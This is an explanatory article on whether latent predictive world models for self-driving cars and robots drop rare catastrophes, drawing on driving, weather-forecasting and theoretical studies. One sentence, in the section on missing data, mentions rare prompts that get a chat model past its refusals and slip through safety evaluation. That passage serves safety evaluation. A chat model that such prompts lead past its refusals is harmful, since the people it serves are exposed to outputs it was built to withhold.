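# Do latent predictive world models erase rare catastrophic events?

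## World models that predict in latent space, and what it means to erase an event

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually given the actions of an agent such as a robot or a self-driving car. Researchers train it on recordings, and the agent uses it to compare actions before taking one. Early versions predicted future camera images pixel by pixel. Many newer ones compress each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict only the next latent state.

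These models compress what they observe, and their designers want them to leave out details that nobody could predict. Most of those details are irrelevant, like the movement of leaves. But disasters are also hard to predict, and recordings contain very few of them. A model built to drop unpredictable detail might therefore drop rare catastrophes too, and an agent planning with it might steer into a danger that the model doesn't represent.

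### One pass through a driving system

In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a driving planner that starts with four frames from a front camera, covering about two seconds.

The encoder turns each frame into a latent state. Here, a large pretrained vision network first produces a grid of vectors, one per image patch, and a small learned layer then cuts the number of patches by a factor of 16 and the length of each vector from 1,024 numbers to 256.

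The predictor takes the recent latent states and an action (a small change in the car's position and heading) and computes the latent state half a second later. It then takes that output as input for the next step. Eight steps produce a four-second imagined future, called a rollout, which consists of latent states rather than pictures.

The planner draws 256 candidate trajectories from a fixed library and runs a rollout for each. A cost function then gives every candidate one number: the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. The planner picks the cheapest. All this takes 0.8 seconds on one GPU, and in tests the chosen path ended 4.0 metres on average from where the human driver had ended up. (The goal image was the frame that the human driver's camera recorded four seconds later, which is generous, since a car on the road has no such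 picture.)

Robot arms work in much the same way. In *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the planner samples action sequences at random, keeps the best, and samples again around those. After a few rounds, it executes only the first action before observing the scene again.

### The latent prediction loss and why it invites collapse

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give the training objective in about its simplest form. The encoder computes zₜ = enc(oₜ) from the observation oₜ. The predictor computes ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ) from that latent state and the action aₜ. Training then reduces the error

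L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

averaged over the recorded transitions. This is a latent predictive objective, and the family of models that use it goes by the name JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture.

Both terms in the subtraction come from networks that are still learning, which allows a failure called collapse. If the encoder and predictor always return the same vector c, the error is c − c = 0, even though the model can't tell an open road from a brick wall. An anti-collapse regulariser is a second loss term that prevents this by controlling how the latent states of different observations spread out.

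Total collapse is easy to notice, but partial collapse is harder to see. If the predictor keeps getting one feature wrong, the encoder can lower the loss by dropping that feature and using the space for a more predictable one. Neither loss term accounts for which features are dangerous to lose.

### Four ways to train the latent state

Latent prediction is one option among several, and the alternatives matter here because they are what a JEPA has to be compared with.

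In the older approach, the model reconstructs what it observed. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the general scheme, and the Dreamer series of reinforcement learning agents is the best-known example. An encoder compresses the observation, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and a decoder rebuilds the observation from the latent state. The dynamics model usually samples from a probability distribution, so repeated rollouts can give different futures. Leaving a visible object out of the latent state increases the reconstruction error, because the rebuilt image will be wrong where the object was. The increase depends on how many pixels the object covers, so it is very small for a distant pedestrian.

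*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a JEPA world model as one whose dynamics model learns only from a predictive loss in latent space. Such a model doesn't reconstruct images or predict rewards or values.

A world model can also use an encoder that is already trained. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) freezes DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on images, and trains only a predictor on top. The loss is the same squared error, but the targets no longer move, so collapse can't happen. Terver and colleagues count DINO-WM as a JEPA because of its loss, but it differs in how hazards can be lost. The prediction error can't remove anything from a frozen encoder, so whatever is missing from the latent state was already missing when DINOv2 finished training. *V-JEPA 2* combines the two approaches.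 Its encoder learns by latent prediction on internet video, then stays frozen while a second predictor learns about robot actions.

Finally, a model can learn from rewards. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) arranges world models on a spectrum from faithful copies of the observation to states that keep only what bears on value. It puts MuZero and TD-MPC2, two planning systems from reinforcement learning, near the second end. Training directly pushes such a model to represent a hazard, provided that the training data included a penalty for it. The types overlap, since Dreamer predicts rewards as well as images. Zhou and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning models of this kind often also learn when an episode terminates. If a crash ends the episode, the training signal therefore marks it, which doesn't happen in reward-free recordings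 like those DINO-WM and LeWorldModel use.

Learning from rewards ties the model to one task, but Kim also explains why one might accept this drawback. A latent state that is sufficient for prediction need not be sufficient for control, because two situations can lead to identical forecasts of what the camera will see and still call for different actions.

### The argument for ignoring what cannot be predicted

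The case for discarding information comes mostly from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since left to start AMI Labs, for which he reportedly raised $1bn (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) illustrates the argument with driving. A driver has to anticipate what other cars will do but doesn't need to predict the position of each leaf on the roadside trees, so the encoder should be free to discard information about the leaves.

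The present observation doesn't contain everything needed to predict the future. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese-language report on LeCun's keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV 2026, uses the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. What the camera records next depends on whether somebody walks in, and the current frame doesn't determine that. More data won't remove this uncertainty. A model that has to predict pixels is therefore penalized for errors it can't avoid, and uses capacity on them that it could have used for things it can predict.

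Dropping detail also lets a model predict further ahead. Someone who sees a cook making crêpes can be fairly sure that flour, milk and eggs are coming, but can't predict the exact path of the cook's hands beyond a moment. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) compares this with physics, where one picks a few relevant variables, predicts those and eliminates the rest. Dropping detail makes planning faster too. *V-JEPA 2*'s planner takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating video takes roughly four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, repeats this comparison and presents the speed as a main advantage of the approach.

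On LeCun's account, a model would discard the leaves but keep the possibility of a reckless driver. The same 2022 page describes a driver who slows down at an intersection in case another car fails to stop at its stop sign. LeCun's design included an extra variable for such cases, and varying it makes the predictor produce a range of plausible futures. JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a summary of the position paper that followed, illustrates this with a car coming to a fork in the road, where the variable determines which branch the car takes.

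This is a good argument, but it has a gap. The stated aim is to keep important details and ignore irrelevant ones, while the mechanism sorts details by how hard they are to predict. That works for leaves, which are both unpredictable and irrelevant, but not for the car that may run the stop sign, which is unpredictable and important. The extra variable is supposed to handle cases like the car. Most working systems don't have one. Terver and colleagues describe JEPA world models as deterministic, giving up the ability to express randomness in exchange for speed and abstraction, and *From Generation to Simulation* notes that a probabilistic JEPA has so far been verified only in theory and toy experiments.

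So current systems follow about half of the 2022 proposal, the part that discards detail. Assran and colleagues trained *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of video, and describe it as learning the predictable aspects of a scene while ignoring details such as each blade of grass in a field. LeWorldModel applies the same principle at a small scale, with 15 million parameters and a few hours of training on one GPU. Two more systems appeared in autumn 2026. *H-JEPA* stacks several JEPA world models at increasingly long time scales, and *LeWAM* trains one model both to predict latent states and to propose actions.

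*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a second model, also named LeWAM, and reports as a strength that its latent space is free of visual features that do not affect the task's dynamics. This is probably a strength for most purposes, but the latent space may also omit a cliff edge that no recorded trajectory crossed, since the edge may not affect the recorded dynamics. AMI Labs also describes its models as "ignoring unpredictable details", and adds that agents will plan subject to safety guardrails.

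### What makes an event rare and catastrophic

A rare catastrophic event has a small probability p and causes a harm C so large that p × C still matters to the decision. A hazard is a state in which the catastrophe has begun or can no longer be avoided.

Take a hazard with p = 1 in 10,000 per time step and C = 1,000,000. Its expected cost is

p × C = 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 per step.

The hazard appears about 100 times in a million recorded steps, or 0.01% of the data. If all other problems, such as late arrivals and hard braking, have an average cost of 1 per step, the hazard accounts for about 99% of the expected cost.

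An ordinary training loss averages over steps, so it weights the hazard by its frequency (0.01% of steps) rather than its share of the expected cost (99%). If the model's average error is 1 on normal steps and 10 on hazard steps, the overall average is 1.0009, and the model appears to work when judged by its training curve. Suppose a planner then uses this model to choose between a direct route that carries the risk and a detour that avoids it at an extra cost of 10. If the model includes the hazard, the detour's expected cost is 90 lower than the direct route's. If the model omits it, the planner always takes the direct route.

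Low frequency is only one reason why a model might lose an event, and it's worth keeping it apart from two others:

- The event may be infrequent. A lorry lying on its side across the lane is perfectly visible, and what happens to a car that keeps going is easy to predict. There are just very few examples.
- The event may be unpredictable. Nothing in the camera image reveals whether the driver on the side road is looking at a phone.
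- The sensors may never show it. Black ice can look exactly like wet asphalt, and then both give the encoder the same input.

All of these can affect the same event, which is partly why people confuse them. More recordings help with the overturned lorry, but ordinary camera frames won't reveal the ice, however many there are.

### Four senses of erasure

"Erased" also has several meanings. In the intersection example, a car on the side road could be about to run its stop sign.

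1. The model may not encode the hazard. A frame with the car and a frame without it give nearly the same latent state, and nothing later in the system can restore the difference from that frame. Assran and colleagues make the general point about their own robot model: its capabilities depend on what information the encoder captured.
2. The model may encode the car and not predict the hazard. The car is there in the latent state, but in every rollout it brakes at the line, because nearly all the cars in the recordings did.
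3. The model may give the hazard too low a probability. It produces several futures, and in some of them the car runs the sign, but at a rate of one in a million instead of one in 10,000. The expected cost drops from 100 to 1, and a precaution that costs 10 no longer looks worth taking. This can only happen in a model that represents probabilities. A deterministic one has a single future for each plan, with the crash either in it or not.
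4. The planner may ignore the hazard. The rollout contains the collision, and the cost function doesn't count it.

The last of these is plausible. The planner in *AD-E2E-JEPA* scores trajectories only by their distance to the goal image, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly optimise for safety. On NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, the system scores 84.1 for driving quality alone and 67.3 once the benchmark multiplies in its safety terms. The drop doesn't prove that the planner ignored dangers present in the rollouts, since an encoder or predictor that missed them would also lower the score. But even with a perfect rollout, the planner could penalise a dangerous trajectory only if it ended further from the goal.

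### Is the latent objective the cause?

When a JEPA misses a disaster, the cause could be the latent objective, the recordings, the sensors or the planner. A fair test of the objective would keep the other three the same, change only how the model learns its latent state, and check whether it still misses the disaster.

All four kinds of training would fail on black ice that the camera can't distinguish from wet road. A planner that only measures distance to a goal would ignore collisions whichever model it used. Rare events should also be a problem for all four, because each normally averages its loss over the data. However, a model that learns from rewards may get a large correction from a single crash if the penalty is large enough.

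A JEPA might do worse on unpredictable events than a model that reconstructs images. If a visible car behaves erratically, the reconstruction model is still penalized for leaving it out, whereas a JEPA can improve its score on the latent predictive objective by omitting it. The specific objection to the latent objective is that it removes things the camera saw and that matter to the decision, only because they were hard to predict, when the same network trained another way on the same data would have kept them.

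## Catastrophes missing from the training data

A world model has to learn how a crash unfolds from recordings of crashes, whatever its training objective. If a dataset contains no crashes, a latent predictive objective has no crash information to discard. The first questions are therefore how likely a dataset is to include a given disaster and what its recordings show happening after a dangerous moment.

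### The chance of having no example

Suppose an event has probability p in each sample, and the samples are independent. The chance that n samples contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

When np = 1, the expected number of examples is one, but the chance of having none is still 37%. That chance falls to 5% at np = 3, so being 95% sure of at least one example takes about 3/p samples.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* puts the average distance between crashes at about 500,000 miles for conventional vehicles. At that rate, a thousand hours of driving at 30 miles an hour would have a 94% chance of containing no crash. A dataset would need 1.5 million miles of driving to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Particular kinds of crash are rarer. If one crash in a hundred involved an overturned lorry, the dataset would need 150 million miles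 to have the same chance of including one.

Real datasets are usually worse than this. Successive video frames are not independent, so a hundred frames of one crash amount to roughly one example. The component that needs the examples must also be trained on them. The internet video used to train V-JEPA 2's encoder probably includes many accidents, but the predictor that handles robot actions is trained on the robot dataset, so its n is the size of that dataset.

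What matters in practice is the chance that an event is missing beforehand and then happens in use. With m samples before deployment and N samples during it, this is

(1 − p)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this formula for safety evaluations, but it applies equally well to training data. In one example, only one prompt in 100 million is likely to get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. In the paper's gridworld, a small simulated maze, about 0.15% of layouts are full of traps. With 96 layouts in evaluation and 1,920 in deployment, the chance that trap-filled layouts appear only in deployment is about 82%. The equivalent chance for the 30,000-mile driving dataset and a fleet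 that goes on to drive five million miles is 94%.

Even sophisticated extrapolation may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a system's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict its behaviour on rare inputs from the common ones alone.

### The curse of rarity

A few examples may not be enough either. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that ordinary data can obscure the information in rare events, and they give a theorem to explain why.

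A network learns from small batches of samples. Each batch yields an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. If one sample in 10,000 contains a hazard and each batch has 40 samples, about 249 out of 250 batches contain no hazard.

The theorem applies to a task where the contributions of ordinary samples cancel out on average, so they add noise to the gradient estimate and only the hazards determine the right direction. It also assumes that the typical size of a sample's gradient doesn't depend on whether the sample shows a hazard. Under those conditions, the variance of the usual gradient estimate is at least 1/p times that of an estimate that sets the contributions of ordinary samples to zero. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is a factor of at least 10,000.

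The first condition doesn't fit a world model very well, since most of what a world model has to learn is ordinary driving. Liu and Feng say neither condition has to hold exactly, but the factor of 10,000 is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. They also give more direct figures on imbalance. In perception for self-driving cars, common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand. The problem gets harder as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous recordings to learn from.

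### Recorded danger usually ends safely

The dangerous moments in driving datasets are unrepresentative as well as rare. The people who record the data are careful drivers who resolve most conflicts before an accident happens. This creates survivorship bias, because a model trained on their recordings learns what follows a dangerous situation mostly from cases that turned out fine.

A dataset might contain 1,000 recordings of a car pulling out in front of the camera. The driver brakes in 999 of them, and all 999 end safely. A model trained on this dataset has plenty of data on cars pulling out, but only one recording of what happens when the driver doesn't brake. A planner has to compare braking with driving on, and a model that hasn't learned to separate the two cases will predict the usual safe ending for both.

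In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in driving models trained only on expert driving, and they describe those models' predictions as consistently safe yet inaccurate. They added 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA to the training data, some of them from a car with randomly chosen steering and speed. This also helped with ordinary driving. On real recordings from a dataset the model hadn't trained on, the gap between the path given to the model and the path in its predicted video was 1.18 without the simulator clips and 0.86 with them.

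Something similar happens with robots. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, includes a case in which the instructions specify that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a clean, successful lift. *MiraBench* calls this optimism bias and attributes it to training data that consisted mostly of successes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured the effect in Cosmos Policy, a robot model that predicts both a video of the future and a value for how well things will go. On 231 failed attempts, the released model's value prediction was too optimistic 71% of the time, and its video 58%. A repaired version reduced these rates to 28% for the value and 45% for the video, so a planner that relied on the video would still have missed many of the failures.

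### Half a second before impact

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is the most detailed test of survivorship bias in driving. It uses 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents involving the car with the camera. The researchers gave each world model one frame from shortly before the collision and the path that car actually took. The model then generated the next 25 frames without any information about how anyone else would move. People labelled whether each video showed a collision, viewing the videos in random order and without knowing which model had produced them.

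Two existing models, Vista and GEM, usually failed to predict the collision. When the prediction started 0.5 seconds before impact, Vista's video showed the collision in 9% of scenes and GEM's in 12%. Their results were also low when the prediction started 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds before impact.

The researchers then sorted the missed collisions by how the generated video had avoided them:

- The camera car left the path it had been given, for instance by slowing down or stopping.
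- The two vehicles moved at the same speed, or the scene froze, so the gap never closed.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user vanished.

The first of these was the most common for both models, and the first two together made up nearly two-thirds of all scenes. In one recording, a van crosses the camera car's path and the two collide. In Vista's version, the van faded out, and in GEM's, the camera car stopped.

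Stopping the camera car is especially bad for planning, because the planner supplies a path to find out what would happen if the car followed it. If the model replaces "drive on" with "brake", the planner gets the outcome of braking, and driving on looks safe.

Of the three causes of loss, infrequency seems the best explanation. The researchers argue that uncertainty about the distant future can't account for failures half a second before impact. The sensors could account for some of them, since a single still frame doesn't show how fast the other vehicle is moving. However, a third model given the same frame and path produced the collision in 86% of scenes.

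### Adding accident videos

The third model is the researchers' own, which they call a neutral world model. They trained it on ordinary driving from the nuScenes dataset and clips from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. Crash clips made up 41% of the training samples. The researchers also gave extra weight in the training loss to the parts of the image occupied by other road users, because a loss that weights the whole image equally mostly measures errors in the background.

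The researchers also tested the model on collision-free clips to see whether it would generate crashes there too. They then used the model to choose between actions. For each scene, it generated one video per candidate path, and a reward function scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort.

| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real collision reproduced, starting 0.5 s before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
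| False collisions, ordinary clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions, nuScenes clips | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Driving score of the chosen paths on NAVSIM | 0.637 | not tested | 0.783 |
| Correct choice before a dummy crosses the road | 100% | not tested | 90% |
| Correct choice while the dummy is crossing | 30% | not tested | 100% |

The NAVSIM test used 200 scenes in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one was good. Always picking the better path would score 0.959. Picking at random would score between about 0.48 and 0.58, so Vista's predictions were only a little better than chance.

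The dummy tests used a real van on a controlled route, with a pedestrian dummy pulled across the road on a cart. The six trials included 60 decisions between driving on and braking, and the human safety driver's choice counted as correct. In one crossing, the reward based on Vista's videos was 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking. With the neutral world model, the rewards were 0.06 and 0.98. The neutral model made three mistakes, each time braking too early at the last decision before the dummy started to cross.

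These are large improvements, and the dummy tests make it hard to argue that the model only learned what accident footage looks like. There are some reasons for caution:

- The accident scenes in the test were different videos from those in training, but they came from the same dataset. This probably helped the new model in the 86% result.
- The study has no version of the new model trained without the accident videos. The new model also differs from Vista and GEM in other ways, including its loss, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the data.
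- The false-collision rates rest on few clips. The 8% is four clips out of 50.
- The model takes 23 seconds to generate one clip, which is far too slow for a moving car.

The false collisions matter more than the table suggests. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 10,000 situations, and a model predicts 86% of the real collisions but also predicts a false one in 1% of ordinary situations. Then only about one in 117 of its predicted collisions would be real. A model trained on 41% crashes learns what crashes look like but not how often they happen.

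### Why this is not a JEPA problem

Vista, GEM and the neutral world model all generate video, and none uses a latent predictive objective. They have to generate the whole picture, including the van, yet two of them still left out the collision. In terms of the four senses of erasure, the van was in the input but the collision was missing from the prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems in world models, likewise lists incomplete data and unsuitable objectives as separate sources of failure.

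A JEPA trained on data from the same careful drivers would have the same gap, and its objective might then remove more information. But if a JEPA fails to predict a crash, that alone is weak evidence against the objective, since models that generate every pixel also fail.

There is also some evidence that a latent model can represent collisions when the data include them. *SAFER* (2026) describes a latent world model for driving that learned from the failures of partly trained drivers in simulation, including crashes. In CARLA tests, it predicted recorded collisions before they happened and raised no false alarms on collision-free driving. However, an expert annotated every state in its training data, and the model learned to predict collision probabilities directly, so this result can't be credited to the crash data alone. A JEPA trained on unlabelled recordings gets no such supervision.

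### Removing the strongest storms from a weather model

Training the same model with and without disasters in its data, and changing nothing else, isolates the effect of the missing data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training data don't contain it.

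They used FourCastNet, which takes the current state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Starting from records for 1979 to 2015, they built five training sets:

- the full records;
- the records without any sample containing a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5), which removed about a quarter of the data;
- the records with a random quarter removed and all the strong cyclones kept;
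- the records without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific;
- the records without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each set, 25 in total, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The central air pressure in these storms fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

The models trained on the full records forecast the storms fairly well but underestimated their strength. The models trained with a random quarter of the records removed also forecast them fairly well, which shows that the amount of data didn't cause the third group, trained without strong cyclones, to fail. That group's training data had no tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, and its forecasts barely went below 980. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one.

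Some forecasts started from a storm already stronger than anything in the reduced training set, and these models predicted that it would weaken. This is a lot like the van vanishing from Vista's video. In both cases, the danger was in the input, and the prediction moved back towards what was common in training.

None of this was visible in the usual scores. The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues call these models' errors false negatives, since the forecast looks normal despite being wrong.

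This is much cleaner evidence than the driving study's, because only the data changed. The test was also a hard one, because the reduced training set lacked Category 3 and 4 storms as well. It therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on Category 4 storms could forecast a Category 5. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of disaster. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that newer probabilistic models improve cyclone forecasts in several respects, but their training records contain strong cyclones, so those results don't settle whether a model can forecast such storms without having trained on any.

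### What carried over from other regions

The models that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better. When Sun and colleagues tested these models on Category 5 storms in that ocean, the models predicted that the storms would strengthen, and many forecasts put the pressure well below 970 hectopascals. The models without Western Pacific cyclones matched the fully trained ones on three of the 13 storms there. The models missing one ocean's strong cyclones had apparently learned about such storms from the other oceans, even though the inputs implicitly include location.

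The training set without strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help the model predict the missing cyclones. Such storms get their energy in a different way, and their winds relate differently to pressure. Similar pressure alone wasn't enough, and transfer seems to depend on how an event develops.

A follow-up paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), looked at the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, whereas the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast over 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

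Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and they think the models learned from those, which they call translocation. They therefore distinguish regional gray swans, which are new to one place, from global ones, which are stronger than any similar event in the training data anywhere. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch would have cost too much, so the evidence for translocation comes from fine-tuning experiments and an analysis of which parts of the map influence the forecast. This makes the conclusion less certain than the cyclone result.

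If driving works the same way, a developer doesn't need a recording of every disaster on every road. The neutral world model is encouraging because it learned about collisions from other people's dashcams and then chose correctly for a van in Wisconsin whose camera it had never trained on. Footage of an overturned lorry in another country would probably help too, but relying on footage of thousands of lorries that braked in time would be riskier.

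## Which features a latent predictive objective keeps

The encoder may leave out a disaster even if the recordings contain it and the camera shows it clearly, because a latent state can hold only a limited number of features. A feature is any number you can compute from an observation, such as the distance to the car in front, or a value that is 1 when a lorry lies across the lane and 0 otherwise.

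Mathematically, whether a latent predictive objective keeps a feature depends on how well the feature's present value predicts its next one, not on how often the feature appears. Some rare hazards are therefore less likely to be erased than one might expect, and others are much more likely to be.

### The rule in words

Anti-collapse regularisers stop the encoder from lowering the prediction error by shrinking every feature. In the simplest version, each feature must have a variance of 1. The features must also be uncorrelated, so that the encoder can't fill the latent state with copies of one feature.

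The encoder can then reduce the error only by choosing features that are easier to predict. A feature's autocorrelation is the correlation between its value now and its value one step later. Whether it is raining has an autocorrelation close to 1 from one video frame to the next, while random camera noise has one close to 0. An encoder with room for 100 features gets the lowest error by keeping the 100 uncorrelated features with the highest autocorrelation.

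### The spectral argument

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, make this precise. LeJEPA is a simplified JEPA without a predictor, whose loss directly compares the latent states of two successive observations. Write x and x′ for two successive states of the world and f₁, …, f_d for the features. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ E[(fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x))²].

Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 at both times, so expanding the square gives

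L = 2d − 2 Σᵢ E[fᵢ(x′) fᵢ(x)].

The remaining expectation is the autocorrelation of feature i. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the autocorrelations.

To find the best features, Klindt and colleagues use the transition operator T, which turns a feature into its expected next value:

(Tf)(x) = E[f(x′) | x].

For some features φ, this only multiplies the feature by a number: Tφ = λφ. Such a feature is an eigenfunction of T, and λ is its eigenvalue. If φ has variance 1, its autocorrelation is

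E[φ(x′) φ(x)] = E[φ(x) · (Tφ)(x)] = λ E[φ(x)²] = λ.

Every other feature is a mixture of eigenfunctions. If the first eigenfunction contributes a share w₁ of its variance, the second a share w₂ and so on, its autocorrelation is w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …, where the shares add up to 1. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the best single feature is the eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue. The best second feature, uncorrelated with the first, is the next eigenfunction, and the best d features are the first d. (Rotating these d features doesn't change the loss, so a single coordinate of the latent state needn't match a single eigenfunction.)

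Klindt and colleagues work this out for a world of independent Gaussian variables that all have the same autocorrelation ρ. A variable itself has eigenvalue ρ, its quadratic version has ρ², and its cubic version has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so the encoder does best by keeping the variables themselves. They prove that the encoder then recovers the true variables up to a rotation, and that, in the class of worlds they study, this is guaranteed only when the variables are Gaussian.

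That helps with hazards that are extreme values of an ordinary quantity. If the latent state contains the distance to the car in front, a planner can detect when that distance is dangerously short without needing a separate feature for it.

### Where the argument stops

The proof concerns the best possible encoder with unlimited data. It doesn't cover how much data training needs, or whether training finds that encoder.

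Most world models also have a predictor, which slightly changes the ranking of features. An indicator light that flips in every frame has an autocorrelation ρ of −1, the worst possible value for LeJEPA, but a predictor can learn to flip the sign. For a single feature and a linear predictor, the smallest error is 1 − ρ², so only the absolute value of ρ matters. In a test with eight variables, Klindt and colleagues found that adding a predictor barely changed how well the encoder recovered them.

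A more serious limitation is that the clean version of the theory assumes reversible dynamics, as *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A recording of a reversible process has the same statistics when played backwards, which is not true of a car crash. Without reversibility, an event can be predictable without being persistent. If a hazard lasts one frame and always follows a one-frame warning, its autocorrelation is about 0, but anyone who saw the warning could predict it perfectly.

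Klindt and colleagues also tried images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian assumptions, the encoder recovered up to 95% of their variance. On recordings of an arm that had learned to reach for targets, the result depended on the gap between the two frames in each training pair. With a gap of one frame, the encoder recovered 71% of the variance of the slower joint and none of the faster joint's, even though their autocorrelations were almost equal, at 1.000 and 0.999. This fits the ranking well. But with a gap of eight frames it recovered about 80% for both joints, and with 16 or more it recovered the faster joint better. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the rule is a good guide to what the objective favours but is less reliable for predicting what a particular network learns.

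### Two equally rare hazards

The example below is an original calculation with invented numbers, not a result from a published study. A hazard starts in any safe frame with probability a and, once it has started, ends with probability b per frame. In the long run, it fills a share of the frames equal to

p = a / (a + b).

Let y be 1 during the hazard and 0 otherwise. The chance that the next frame contains the hazard is 1 − b if the current frame does, and a if it doesn't. The difference between these two chances is the autocorrelation of y:

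ρ = 1 − a − b.

| | Persistent hazard | One-frame hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting, a | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of ending, b | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average length | 100 frames | 1 frame |
| Share of all frames, p | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Autocorrelation, ρ | 0.99 | about 0 |
| LeJEPA loss for this feature, 2 − 2ρ | 0.02 | about 2 |
| Average number of episodes in a million frames | 1 | 100 |

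The persistent hazard could be an overturned lorry that stays in view as the car approaches, and the one-frame hazard could be a stone flying at the windscreen. Although both take up the same share of the recordings, the predictive objective strongly rewards the encoder for keeping information about the lorry and gives no reward for keeping information about the stone.

Whether a latent predictive objective keeps a feature depends more on how far ahead the model predicts than on how rare the feature is. If *a* were a thousand times smaller, the lorry would be a thousand times rarer, but its autocorrelation from one frame to the next would still be 0.99. Predicting 50 frames ahead instead of one lowers the correlation to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

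With finite data, the comparison is less favourable to the lorry, because the objective favours it but it has far fewer independent examples than the stone. A million frames contain about 100 separate episodes of the stone. They contain one episode of the lorry on average, and may easily contain none. Even if they do contain one, its 100 frames show the same lorry on the same road, so the encoder might learn to recognise that stretch of road instead.

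To have a variance of 1, a feature that is active in one frame in 10,000 must be about 100 standard deviations from its mean whenever it is active. A variance requirement alone allows this, but a regulariser that pushes features towards a bell-shaped distribution may not.

### Rare transitions in molecules

In chemistry, researchers use closely related methods to find rare events. A simulated protein vibrates constantly but may fold or unfold only a few times in millions of frames. Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) finds the combinations of measurements, such as distances between atoms, that have the highest autocorrelation over a chosen delay. VAMPnets use neural networks for much the same purpose.

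These methods work because the protein stays folded or unfolded for a long time. If it switches with a probability of one in a million per frame in either direction, the feature "folded" has an autocorrelation of 0.999998, far above that of any vibration. A method that favours slow features will therefore rank "folded" first, even though the transition is rare.

The leading eigenfunction can also contain information about what is about to happen. Rearranging Tφ = λφ gives φ(x) = E[φ(x′) | x] / λ, so an eigenfunction's present value is proportional to its expected next value. Suppose a half-folded shape leads to the folded state 30% of the time and to the unfolded state otherwise. If λ is close to 1, the eigenfunction's value for that shape will be about 30% of the way from its unfolded value to its folded value. Similarly, for a driving hazard that persists once it has begun, the ideal feature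 would rise when the warning signs appeared, before the hazard began.

So predictive objectives don't always erase rare events, but molecules are an unusually favourable case. The folded and unfolded states may both be common, with only the switch between them being rare. Chemists can also run more simulations until they have enough switches, and at equilibrium the motion is reversible. By contrast, a driving dataset may contain no crashes at all, and the recording usually stops after a crash.

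### Competition from slow distractors

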